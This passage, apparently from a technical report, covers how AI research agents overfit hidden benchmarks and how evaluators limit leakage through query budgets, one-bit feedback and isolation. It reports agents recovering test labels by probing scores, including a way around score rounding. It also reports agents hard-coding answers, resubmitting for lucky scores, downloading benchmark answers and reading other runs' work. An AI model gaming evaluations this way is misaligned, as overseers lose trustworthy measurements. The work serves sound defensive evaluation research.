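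3. If they differ by more, the server returns the hidden score with noise added, redraws the noise in the threshold and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget runs out, the server stops answering.

If a method scores 80% on the open set and 79% on the hidden set, the server returns 80%. If the hidden score were 70%, the server would return about 70%, and the agent would know that the method had overfitted the open set. Because the server reveals little about the hidden set when the scores agree, the number of queries can grow exponentially with *n*, provided that the number of overfitted methods stays well below $n^2$.

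In the simulation with 10,000 noise variables, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the variables weakly informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier. However, they used much less noise than their proof requires, and they say the theoretical settings are not meant for direct use. Their formula requires about 65 million hidden items to answer 500 queries within 5 points of the truth 95% of the time, with a budget of ten.

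The Ladder, by Blum and Hardt, needs no open set.

1. The server remembers the best score so far.
2. If a new method beats that score by more than a fixed step η, the server rounds the new score to a multiple of η, returns it and stores it as the new best.
3. Otherwise the server returns the old best score again.

The proof bounds the number of different score histories an agent could have seen. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by η only about 1/η times, so a record of which submissions improved, and to what score, is enough to reconstruct the whole exchange. That record takes at most $(1/\eta+2)\log_2(4k/\eta)$ bits. A smaller η makes the scores finer but allows more possible records, and the best choice of η gives an error of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, so the limit on answering every query accurately does not apply to the Ladder. Blum and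 Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, even for methods fixed in advance.

The Ladder's guarantee is also loose for small sets. For 500 submissions, it limits the error only to about 35 points with 1,000 items and 7 points with 100,000. Blum and Hardt got better results in experiments with a version that replaces the fixed step with one standard error of the difference between two submissions. Against a voting attack on 4,000 labels, its error was no larger than chance would produce in the best of *k* random lists. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the ranking hardly changed.

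If each account has a separate Ladder, a competitor with several accounts can combine the information from all of them. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed for an error of ε then grows as $M/\varepsilon^3$ for *M* accounts, ignoring logarithmic factors. Nine agents that share their results but have separate Ladders would therefore require nine times as many items as one agent for the same guarantee. An evaluator can avoid this by running a single Ladder for the whole team.

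### Why short messages limit overfitting

The Ladder's proof is an instance of a more general description-length bound. Suppose the final method depends on the hidden set only through a message of *b* bits. At most $2^b$ different methods could have resulted, and the bound for methods fixed in advance applies to all of them at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\left|\text{hidden score}-\text{true score}\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

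For 1,000 items and 95% confidence, the limit is 7 points for a 10-bit message and 19 points for a 100-bit one. Each exact score on 1,000 items can convey up to 10 bits, so 500 scores can convey up to 5,000 bits. Recording every label takes only 1,000 bits.

How much leaks depends on the number of possible sequences of answers, so an agent can ask many questions if nearly all the answers are predictable. Bertran and colleagues give the example of a search with 50 queries on 5,000 items. The server reports only whether each model improved on the best so far, and it stops after seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the agent learns nothing from that answer, and the bound on its score is 2.4 points. By the seventh improvement there are about 14 million possible sequences, but the bound has grown only to 4.7 points.

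The message can also be a description of the method. If a fresh agent can rebuild a method from one line of text and the training data, the rebuilt version can't have overfitted the hidden set by much, however long the original search was. In 2026 experiments, methods from ordinary agent searches could mostly be rebuilt this way. The bound applies only to the rebuilt version, and it fails if the fresh agent has other information about the hidden set, for example from pretraining.

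### What happened when people reused benchmarks

These bounds describe the worst case, in which an agent uses its scores to overfit the hidden set as much as possible. Human researchers' reuse of test sets has done much less harm. Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, after researchers had tuned models on both for almost a decade. Still, each point of accuracy gained on the old CIFAR-10 images corresponded to a gain of 1.7 points on the new ones, and each point gained on the old ImageNet images corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ones. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 98.4% on the old images to 95.5% on the new ones, while a weaker model's fell from 88.5% to 77.5%.

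Recht and colleagues recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly when they used only the easiest images they had collected, which suggests that the new test images were slightly harder. Their argument against adaptation assumes that later models had adapted more than earlier ones, so it doesn't rule out a bias that inflated every model's score equally.

The evidence from Kaggle conflicted at first. In 2014 Dwork and colleagues wrote that scores on Kaggle's reused test sets frequently showed significant overfitting, citing discussions on the company's blog and forums. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues reached their more reassuring result by comparing each contest's public ranking with results on a separate, private set that the organizers used only once. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in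 GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says the result deeply surprised its authors, who emphasize that public rankings predicted the private ones well.

One reason may be that models tend to make the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which would reduce the winner's bias for equally good models by more than a third. Under their bound for methods fixed in advance, the similarity lets an evaluator test about four times as many models with the same accuracy. They also found high similarity in two large automated searches on CIFAR-10, so it does not require human researchers.

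Mania and colleagues also list explanations from other researchers. People who check only whether they have beaten the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves, and they may make little use of older results. A benchmark with many classes is also harder to exploit, because a wrong answer doesn't reveal which of the other labels is right.

### Whether agents get the same protection

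Several of these protections are weaker for automated safety research. Agents keep logs of every score, and both Anthropic studies let agents read each other's results, so old and unsuccessful attempts remain available. Safety benchmarks often have only two possible outcomes, such as whether a model refused a request or which of two replies is better, so learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one.

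The benchmarks are also much smaller than ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues calculated that an evaluator could score 257,397 models on that set and expect every score to be within 1 percentage point of the true value, provided the models were fixed in advance. For 150 fixed methods and a 200-item benchmark, roughly the numbers in Chen and colleagues' study, the standard bound on the error is 15 points, and it can only get looser if researchers use earlier scores to choose later methods.

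Kaggle contestants also had less incentive to overfit the public set, because they knew that a separate set would decide the final ranking. An agent told to maximize a development score has no such reason to avoid overfitting. Kaggle also limits how often teams can submit, and the photo contest received about nine submissions per team, whereas an agent with no limit can submit much more often.

Leakage also depends on what agents can submit. The attacks on labels require control over individual predictions, which Wen and colleagues' agents had. Chen and colleagues' agents submitted only training methods, so to exploit a single item they would have to change the trained model's behavior on that item without changing it on the others, which is far harder than editing one entry in a list.

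When agents do the research, their models will probably still make similar predictions and have training methods that can be described briefly, since agents tend to propose variations on familiar methods. Both properties limit overfitting to the hidden set, but neither holds for an agent that sets out to recover the labels. Its predictions will match the hidden labels on examples where other models fail, and no short description of a training method could reproduce those predictions.

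## Limiting how often and how precisely agents are scored

An evaluator can leak less information about a hidden set by answering fewer queries or by giving less precise answers. These controls work separately, and the table shows the effect of each for a hidden set of 5,000 items. Each entry is the largest error, in percentage points, that the description-length bound allows with 95% confidence.

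| What the server returns | 10 queries | 50 queries | 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the search ends | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Whether the method beat the best so far, stopping after seven improvements | 3.2 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Whether the method beat the best so far, with no limit on improvements | 3.2 | 6.1 | 18.7 |
| The score, rounded to the nearest point | 6.7 | 15.2 | 48.0 |
| The exact score | 9.0 | 20.5 | 65.2 |

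Cutting the number of exact scores from 50 to 10 lowers the bound from 20.5 points to 9.0. Keeping all 50 queries but returning only "better" or "not better" lowers it to 6.1. These bounds assume the worst case, in which an agent uses every result to overfit.

### Capping the number of submissions

In the weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues found that agents used the server's PGR scores to recover labels. The agents estimated their uncertainty about each test example, picked the five most uncertain, and changed one answer at a time to work out the correct labels from the scores.

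An agent gains the most by querying the examples it is least sure of. If it is 95% sure of an answer, a query corrects a mistake one time in 20, but if it is guessing, a query corrects one half the time. Even then, five recovered labels would correct only two or three answers. On 1,000 examples, that adds about 0.25 points of accuracy, or 0.013 of PGR if the teacher and the ceiling are 20 points apart. Recovering labels this way becomes a serious problem when an agent does it for hundreds of examples.

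Wen and colleagues report that a cap on submissions suppressed such hacks only when it allowed about 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of search. Under any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions and the same hacks appeared. This is unsurprising because an agent that knows its current score needs only five more submissions to recover five labels. The researchers mention the finding in passing and don't compare specific caps, so the figure of 10 is a rough guide. A cap that tight would also leave nine agents with about one score each. They would need a separate labeled development set for everyday decisions and would use the hidden set only for occasional checks.

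A cap on how often agents are scored also fails if each result is too detailed. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, agents wrote programs that used error-prone transcripts to identify which Quran verses a person had recited. After each experiment, the evaluator printed the correct verse numbers for the recordings the program got wrong. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, did only 16 to 30 experiments in each of three runs, but its final programs contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers. That is more than one per experiment, whereas an agent that changes one answer at a time and sees only a score learns one label per query. Anthropic's Claude Code had the same instructions and hard-coded no verse numbers.

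The researchers then stopped printing the correct answers, added a held-out split, told the agents about it and isolated the runs from each other. Codex no longer hard-coded any verse numbers. They made all four changes at once, so the experiment can't show which of them was responsible for ending the hard-coding.

### Reducing each answer to one bit

Bertran and colleagues tested how much performance agents lose when they receive less detailed feedback. They ran a Claude Opus agent on eight datasets, covering census incomes, synthetic gene-expression data, movie-review sentiment, two image-classification problems, image generation, language modeling and reward modeling (predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer). Most validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, and the researchers kept another set of the same size for a final test.

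The agent received either the numerical score of each model or a single bit indicating whether the model had improved on the best so far. The researchers ran each condition three times per dataset. On the final test data, agents with one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat those with full scores on all eight datasets. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between very different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer.

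This result may not carry over to small safety benchmarks. With 5,000 examples, the standard error of an accuracy score is at most 0.7 points, so most sizable reported improvements are real. With 200 examples, it can reach 3.5 points. An agent that receives only one bit can't tell whether a method won by one example or by twenty, and it might run many experiments that build on a lucky result.

The advantage of one-bit feedback is that it allows a much tighter guarantee. With Bertran and colleagues' limits of 50 queries and seven improvements on 5,000 examples, the bound on the error grows only from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. Since the first query always counts as an improvement, the best model after the *j*-th improvement depends only on where the other *j* − 1 fell among the remaining 49 queries, which gives

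$$N_j=\binom{49}{j-1}$$

possible records. The bound for methods fixed in advance covers all the models they could lead to. Dividing the 5% chance of error equally among the seven improvements gives

$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\left(2N_j\cdot 7/0.05\right)}{2\cdot 5000}}.$$

For the fourth improvement, for example, there are 18,424 records and the limit is 3.9 points. All seven limits hold at once with 95% confidence, but only if the evaluator fixes both budgets before the search rather than picking them afterwards to get a narrow interval.

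The intervals shrink further when accuracy is far from 50%, because such scores vary less. For a model with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a more exact calculation narrows the interval from 4.7 points on either side of the score to 2.5 points below it and 2.0 above. Across the five classification tasks, validation and final test accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, all well inside the intervals.

Even if the server gives only one-bit answers, an agent can recover labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the server reports an improvement. The limit on improvements stops this after about 12 queries, because an agent changing predictions on examples where it is guessing will succeed about half the time and use up its remaining six improvements. The server can also require a minimum gain, as the original Ladder does. If an improvement has to be at least half a percentage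 point, or 25 examples out of 5,000, changing a single prediction has no visible effect.

### Rebuilding methods from short summaries

Bertran and colleagues also tested how much information the validation set had contributed to the methods that agents found using full scores. After each search, one agent read the logs and summarized the method behind every new best score in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or fragments of words). A fresh agent then tried to rebuild the method from that summary and the training data. It had no access to the validation set or the original code and was told not to do any tuning. One summary for the sentiment task listed a small pretrained language model, its learning rate, batch size and a few other settings.

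The fresh agents reproduced 38 of 41 results with either 32 or 64 tokens. They failed on two of the seven ImageNet results and one of the eight CIFAR-10 results. For one language model, the researchers kept shortening the summary. Performance held up at 16 tokens but dropped sharply at 8, when the summary no longer included the batch size and two details of the architecture.

The criterion for success was lenient. A rebuilt model passed if its result was within 5% of the original in relative terms, which is more than 4 points for a model with 94% accuracy. On the sentiment task, fresh agents with an empty summary reached 91.1% and the search with one-bit feedback ended at 94.3%, so a summary was hardly necessary to pass. The census task was similar, at 79.2% and 81.9%. The gene-expression task is better evidence, because agents with an empty summary reached only 61.8%, against 74.9% for the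 one-bit search. Fresh agents still reproduced all four results on that task from 32 tokens.

The formal guarantee for these summaries is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 32 tokens can carry more than 500 bits, so the bound for 5,000 examples is about 20 points. Most such strings would be nonsense, so the summaries actually carry much less information, but Bertran and colleagues leave open how to measure it.

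They also made agents overfit on purpose, to check that the test fails when it should. They let the agents read the validation examples and labels and told them to care only about validation performance. On five tasks they also shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 images, and on two they added wrong labels. The agents responded by training on the validation data. Of the 102 checkpoints where an agent reached a new best score, 38 had a validation result more than 10% better than the result on the final test data.

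Fresh agents given 128-token summaries could not reproduce these gains. In all 38 cases, the original model beat the rebuilt one by more than 5% on the validation set. The same check wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64 checkpoints. This is a strong result for crude overfitting, although the 38 detections are not independent, because checkpoints from the same search resemble each other. The check would miss milder cases. For example, a method with a true accuracy of 80% that scored 83% through luck would have a relative advantage of less than 4%, below both thresholds.

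### When agents can reach the data

In Bertran and colleagues' ordinary searches, the validation examples were outside the agent's workspace, and agents could use them only by asking the server for feedback. When agents could open the validation files, they exploited them on every task. On three tasks, the researchers changed only the prompt and the access, so small validation sets and wrong labels cannot fully explain the exploitation. The experiment does not separate the effect of access from that of the more aggressive prompt.

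A query budget limits only the information that passes through the server. If an agent can download the test items or remembers them from pretraining, the bounds above no longer apply, however few queries it makes. This is a realistic concern because many safety benchmarks are public. Chen and colleagues told their agents, which could search the web, which benchmarks the evaluator used during the search, and therefore relied on a monitor to reject any method that used benchmark data.

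### Resubmitting for a luckier score

Unlimited scoring on a held-out metric also encourages agents to collect lucky results. In 2026 the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization, ran teams of four to six Claude agents on research tasks, typically for about 16 hours. Each run produced a couple of hundred submissions, and the system scored every one on the held-out metric and posted the result on a leaderboard. This turned the held-out metric into a development metric.

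In one run, the agents had to teach a model artificial concepts that combined several attributes, such as a color, an animal and a shape. One agent dismissed the public metric as uninformative and worked on the held-out metric directly. Another decided that the differences between its best settings were mostly noise, and submitted more than ten near-copies because only its highest score would count. When the researchers asked about its goal mid-run, the agent described this strategy openly and said it would have stopped much sooner without the competition. The researcher in charge had at first thought all the agents were doing valuable work.

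In another run, AI judges graded a blog post that the agents were supposed to improve. On one part of the grade, the same text received 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, a difference of more than 60% of the range across all drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents kept resubmitting it. The researchers told them to try new things, changed the scoring weights and supplied a human-written draft, but the agents soon returned to resubmitting. The same thing happened in a repeat run with a different model.

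These are case studies of a few runs, and the agents' original instructions were to maximize the score. An evaluator can weaken the incentive by ranking each method on its average score instead of its highest, and by counting near-copies as repeats of the same method. In Arcadia Impact's most successful run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behavior that would survive further training, and they reached the maximum score almost immediately. They then designed harder tests of their own and used these to find a method that worked. The researchers think the agents did better work because they could no longer raise their score. A rerun of the task went much the same way.

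### Models, aggregates, rounding and isolation

Chen and colleagues' agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, which makes individual labels much harder to recover and slows the agents down. With about 30 minutes of training per submission, five agents working for 48 hours could make at most about 480 submissions per fault, and they made roughly 150. An agent that only edits a list of predictions can submit hundreds of times in an hour. But requiring a model does not prevent lucky re-runs, which were the most common form of cheating in that study.

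Evaluators can also return only aggregate scores, so that agents never see test examples or labels. Chen and colleagues did this, and so did Hambardzumyan and colleagues with AIRA2. But aggregate scores can still carry a lot of information. Chen and colleagues' evaluator returned a separate result for each of the three to five benchmarks, along with their geometric mean and the capability gate's verdict. Four exact scores on benchmarks of 200 items can convey about 31 bits, as much as 31 yes-or-no answers. The separate results help an honest agent by showing which benchmark is holding down the geometric mean.

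Withholding detail has a drawback, which *RoboPhD* (2026) examines in searches limited to a total of 1,500 evaluations. In GEPA, a system in which a language model revises prompts or programs, the validation set returns only an average score, which helps rank candidates but doesn't show the model what went wrong. A validation set of 200 examples left room for only about seven candidates, while one of 100 left room for about 13. The smaller set led to better test scores in all eight comparisons, although according to the paper it also increases the risk of overfitting. The RoboPhD system has no validation set and picks winners by having candidates compete on the training data.

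Rounding hides small changes, but an agent can get around it. On 1,000 items, one corrected answer raises accuracy by 0.1 points, which usually disappears when the server rounds to the nearest point. The agent can first deliberately get wrong some answers it is sure about, until the rounded score is about to change, so that a single answer makes a visible difference again. PGR also needs coarser rounding than accuracy. If the ceiling is only 4 points above the teacher, one answer in 1,000 changes the PGR by 0.025, and rounding to two decimals doesn't hide that change.

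All of these controls depend on the agent having no access to the held-out data. Chen and colleagues stored the data under a separate user account that only the evaluator could read. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a safer approach, in which the researchers assembled the held-out data only after the agent had finished its search. The paper also recommends cutting off internet access, since an agent could otherwise download or reconstruct the data.

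Runs also need to be isolated from each other. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, a Codex agent used a shared version-control database to read another agent's unfinished program, and Claude Code twice saved unrequested notes for future runs. The instructions prohibited neither action. The researchers discarded the affected runs and started each new one from a fresh copy of the files, with no shared history and no test data on disk.

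### Setting a budget

An evaluator can calculate a query budget from the size of the test set and the acceptable error. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that does this for teams that regularly update a model. The team specifies the condition each new model must meet, the tolerated error, the required confidence and the expected number of tests. The tool calculates how many examples the test set needs and alerts the team when it has run all the planned tests. The team then supplies a new test set and can use the old one for development.

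To check 32 models against a minimum accuracy, with a tolerance of 5 points and 99% confidence, a team needs 1,615 examples if the developers never see the results, and 5,358 if they learn after each test whether the model passed. A tolerance of 1 point requires 25 times as many. Renggli and colleagues also offer a compromise in which the team needs only 1,615 examples but replaces the test set as soon as a model passes. Until then the developers have seen only failures, so only one history of results is possible at each step and they learn very little about the test set.

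For searches with other kinds of feedback, the description-length bound can be solved for the number of bits that the server may reveal:

$$b=\frac{2n\varepsilon^2-\ln(2/\delta)}{\ln 2}.$$

The table gives this budget at 95% confidence, rounded down to whole bits.

| Hidden items | Error of 3 points | Error of 5 points | Error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | None | None | None |
| 1,000 | None | 1 | 23 |
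| 5,000 | 7 | 30 | 138 |
| 50,000 | 124 | 355 | 1,437 |

With 5,000 items and a tolerance of 5 points, the server can reveal 30 bits, enough for two exact scores or about 30 one-bit answers. If the search stops after seven improvements, the server can answer about 100 one-bit queries, because most answers will be "not better". With 200 items, the average benchmark size in Chen and colleagues' study, the server can't reveal any bits even at a tolerance of 10 points, because sampling error alone could be nearly 10 points.

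These budgets are conservative for agents that are not trying to extract the labels. Bertran and colleagues' agents received up to several hundred numerical scores per search without noticeable overfitting. An evaluator can allow more queries based on such evidence, but then loses the guarantee.

The budget applies to the test set as a whole, so agents that share results must share one budget. Suppose nine agents work on the same 5,000 items, each with its own budget of 50 one-bit queries and seven improvements. If the agents are isolated, the bound on the error of all nine winners is 4.9 points, compared with 4.7 for a single agent. If they share a leaderboard, each agent's next method can depend on the answers that all the others received, and the bound rises to about 12 points. Giving the team a single budget of 50 queries and seven improvements brings it back to 4.7. A later search that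 starts from the team's notes or code must use the same budget, even if all its agents are new.

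## Measured gaps when agents optimize machine learning tasks

A query budget limits how much an agent could overfit to its scores in the worst case. Several groups have measured how much agents overfit in practice on tasks such as data science contests, transcript matching and games.

### Choosing a submission by its test score

After a search, an agent usually submits the program with the best validation score. To estimate how much this lowers performance, *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo et al., 2025) compares it with submitting the program with the best test score. The paper uses MLE-bench, a collection of Kaggle contests in which an agent wins a medal if its score would have earned one against the original human contestants. According to Hambardzumyan and colleagues, who cite the result, choosing by test score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points.

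Researchers call this hypothetical chooser an oracle. Part of its advantage is luck, because it picks a program using the same test data that are used to score it. Suppose an agent writes 50 programs that each have a true accuracy of 80%, the test has 1,000 items, and the programs' scores have a correlation of 0.6. The oracle's choice would score about 1.8 points above the average program on the test but would be no better on new data, so no validation method could recover that part of the difference.

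Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, removed most of this luck from a similar comparison. They had coding agents write programs that play games, saved every version, and later tested the versions on games the agents had not seen. For a dungeon game, the test used 80 held-out seeds, each of which fixes one random instance of the game. When they used the same seeds to choose and score the best saved version, it beat the version the agent delivered by a median of 0.05 on a scale that combines success and speed. The median advantage fell to 0.01 when they chose the version on half of the seeds and scored it on the other half.

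The smaller figure comes from choosing with only 40 seeds, so a better-informed choice might gain more. Even the 40-seed choice would have improved the score by at least 0.02 in 36 of 100 sessions. Toledo and colleagues' 9 to 13 points probably include some luck of the same kind, but the amount depends on the size of each contest's test set and how similar the submissions were.

### Hiding the labels and fixing the split

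Hambardzumyan, Toledo and several others from that study later built AIRA2, partly to close this gap. In most earlier systems, agents validated their own programs and reported the results. AIRA2 splits the data 80/10/10 into training, search and selection sets once, before the search, and uses the same split for every program in every run. Agents see labels only for the training data. When an agent finishes a program, the system scores it in a separate container and returns a single number. The researchers call this Hidden Consistent Evaluation.

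They tested it on 30 MLE-bench contests, with three 72-hour runs per contest on eight GPUs. Their main measure was percentile rank, the percentage of other entries that a submission beats. In the comparison condition, agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores.

| Time | Hidden, fixed evaluation | Self-reported evaluation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
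| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

In their text, Hambardzumyan and colleagues report gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, which do not match the averages in their results table. Both sets of figures still show a substantial gain, because the standard error of each of the later differences is about 5.5 points if the runs are treated as independent. The share of runs that won a medal was also higher, by 11.3 points at 24 hours and 13.6 at 72.

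An oracle that chose among AIRA2's programs by test score would have gained about 4 more percentile points at 24 hours and slightly fewer at 72 hours. Part of that gain would come from luck, so a better method of choosing programs could be expected to gain fewer than 4 points.

### Noise or memorization

Earlier researchers saw agents' test performance peak and then fall during long searches, and blamed overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that noisy, inconsistent evaluation caused the decline, and that the agents had not memorized the validation data.

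Their explanation is plausible. Noise shared by all programs doesn't affect their ranking, but when every program has its own random sample, none of the noise is shared. If the noise in two programs' scores has a correlation of 0.6 on a shared sample, giving each its own sample of the same size makes the noise in the difference between their scores 1.6 times as large. A mediocre program with an easy sample can then take the lead, and later programs build on it.

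Bugs in the agents' own scoring code can do even more damage. In a contest about predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred, one agent stored the outcomes as text labels but set its scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function therefore reported an error of exactly zero whatever the program predicted. A search that selects programs by this score will always rank that program as the best. The problem is a faulty metric rather than noise or memorization, and only external scoring would expose it.

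The main evidence against memorization comes from AIRA2's two hidden sets, a search set and a selection set that had no influence on the search. If agents had overfitted the search set, programs chosen on it should have lower test scores than programs chosen on the selection set. The difference was marginal, and test performance kept rising even when the final program was chosen on the search set. This is good evidence against what Schneider and colleagues call overtuning, where switching to a new top-scoring program reduces accuracy. The gap between search and test scores could still have grown if search scores rose faster.

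The comparison with self-reported evaluation is harder to interpret, because it changed four things at once:

- whether the agent or the system calculated the score
- whether all programs shared one split
- whether agents could see the validation labels
- whether a separate set chose the final program

Comparing the two hidden sets suggests that the separate selection set contributed little to the gain. The comparison cannot show how much of the rest came from external scoring, the fixed split or the hidden labels. A direct test of the memorization explanation would keep the split and the external scoring fixed and let only some of the agents read the labels.

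Performance under self-reported evaluation also declined less than the argument implies. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe it as peaking early and then degrading, but between 24 and 72 hours the average fell by only half a point and the medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%, which suggests that the search stalled.

AIRA2 used leaked answers when it could find them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran it on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, where it beat the best published result on 11. They read the code and found that only six of the 11 successes were clean. On a task about financial documents, the agent downloaded the benchmark's public repository, extracted the answers and built a lookup table, which scored a perfect 1.0 against a previous best of 0.78. On a language task, it trained on a public file that turned out to contain the test questions. These programs would show no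 gap between validation and test, because they contained the test answers.

The noise explanation therefore fits agents that have no access to the answers, at least for searches of up to three days. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power. Memorization is well documented in agents that can reach the answers, on AIRS-Bench and in the first experiment in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, where Codex wrote verse numbers into its programs.

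### Gaps when every agent uses the same evaluator

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured gaps for six research agents on 18 tasks based on existing research code. Several tasks relate to safety, such as defending against poisoned training data, protecting privacy and making a language model forget specific information. All six agents used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor. Each agent had 100 experiments per run and saw only validation scores. The system then ran a single test on the program with the best validation score. Each agent did three runs per task, for a total of 324 runs.

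Zou and colleagues express each improvement over the starting program as a fraction of the metric's range, so raising accuracy from 60% to 70% counts as 0.10. The gap is the absolute difference between the improvements on the validation data and the test data.

| Agent | How it searches | Mean test improvement | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages | 0.193 | 0.025 |
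| AIDE | Tree search that usually extends the best program | 0.178 | 0.027 |
| Autoresearch | Keeps a change only if validation improves | 0.192 | 0.033 |
| AI Scientist v1 | A separate series of experiments for each idea | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 0.040 |
| OpenEvolve | An evolving population of programs | 0.151 | 0.045 |

These gaps are small, and they are not direct evidence of overfitting, because an absolute difference is positive even when the test result is better than the validation result. If validation and test improvements differed only by unbiased noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, the mean gap would be 0.032, close to the average in the table. The calculation also counts any result worse than the starting program as zero improvement. A method that gains 0.02 on validation and loses 0.05 on the test therefore has a recorded gap of 0.02 instead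 of 0.07.

The two agents with the smallest gaps did relatively well on the test and the two with the largest gaps did relatively poorly, but the comparison includes only six agents. Across the 324 individual runs, the correlation between the gap and the test improvement was slightly positive and not statistically significant.

The kind of task mattered more. Zou and colleagues divided the tasks by how readily the agents had found improvements. On the nine easier tasks, the average gap was 0.054 and the average improvement was 0.28, so the gap was about a fifth of the improvement. On the nine harder tasks, the gap was only 0.015, but the improvement was 0.05, so the gap was nearly a third of the improvement. For Autoresearch, it was about two thirds of the improvement on the harder tasks. A small absolute gap is therefore not reassuring when the improvement is also small.

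Three of the 18 tasks have no worst possible score. For these tasks, Zou and colleagues divide by the starting program's distance from a perfect result, so the averages mix two scales.

### A larger gap with equally good test results

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, the researchers measured the gap for each run after redesigning their experiment to stop the hard-coding. The agents developed their programs on 151 recordings, and the researchers used 107 other recordings for the test. The score is the sum of three error rates: for identifying the wrong verses, for dividing the transcript wrongly between verses, and for failing to reject recordings that contain no recitation. A blank program scores 2.0. Lower is better, so the gap is the test score minus the development score.

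| Run | Experiments | Development error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 12 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.036 |
| Claude Code 2 | 7 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.055 |
| Claude Code 3 | 8 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.064 |
| Codex 1 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.079 |
| Codex 2 | 8 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.543 |
| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.071 |

One of the three hypotheses the researchers wrote down before these runs was that Codex would have a much larger gap than Claude Code. The mean gap was 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude Code, but most of that difference came from a single recording that Codex once accepted by mistake. The test set had only two recordings without recitation, so this mistake added 0.5 to the error. Without this part of the error, the mean gaps are 0.065 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude Code, which is no clear difference with three runs each.

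The researchers also expected the held-out results to narrow or reverse Codex's lead from the first experiment, where its error was less than a tenth of Claude Code's. On the full score, the lead disappeared. On the two components that measure verse matching, Codex still did better, with a mean test error of 0.085 against Claude Code's 0.121, and its runs were more consistent. The researchers counted this hypothesis as half confirmed. Their third prediction, that every run would greatly improve on the blank program, was correct, with test errors 3.4 to 25 times lower.

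On verse matching, Codex had a slightly larger gap than Claude Code but wrote better programs. Its two long runs reduced the development error to 0.008, while its short run stopped at 0.045. All three had similar matching errors on the test, between 0.079 and 0.088, so the extra optimization didn't help but did no measurable harm. An evaluator who ranked methods by the size of their gap would have preferred Claude Code's second program, with a test error of 0.153, to Codex's third, with 0.079.

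A gap also depends on whether the two sets are equally difficult. A collaborator ran another coding tool, Cursor, on the same task under less controlled conditions. All three of its programs did better by 0.06 to 0.08 on the test recordings than on the development recordings. The researchers attribute this to Cursor stopping early. The test recordings might also have been easier, in which case the gaps in the table are too small.

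Afterwards, the researchers used the test set for selection by choosing the program with the lowest test error for their own app. Selecting this way tends to make the chosen program look better than it is (the winner's curse), but the effect is too small here to explain why that program made only about a tenth of the errors of the hand-built software it replaced, which scored 0.760. That software had never been tuned for this metric, so the result is weak evidence of how agents compare with human engineers.

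### Testing agents that agents have improved

A search can produce a research agent instead of a model. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Weco AI, the company that develops AIDE, examined whether such an agent does better on problems that played no part in the search. In their system, an outer agent repeatedly rewrites the code of an inner agent. Each new version works on a fixed collection of programming and machine learning tasks, guided by public scores. The system then grades its solutions on private data and keeps the new version if its average score beats the best so far.

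The private data are a final test of each solution, because the inner agent never receives scores on them, but they are a development set for the search over agents, because the outer agent reads the average grades before proposing the next version. Over eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The 0.778 is probably an overestimate, because it is the highest of many noisy grades.

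Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the first agent, two later versions and a version built by Weco's engineers on four benchmarks that had not influenced the search. The table gives each average score with its standard error. Higher scores are better on all four benchmarks.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (optimization puzzles) | MLE-bench (Kaggle contests) | FML-bench (research code) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) |
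|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.26 ± 0.21 |
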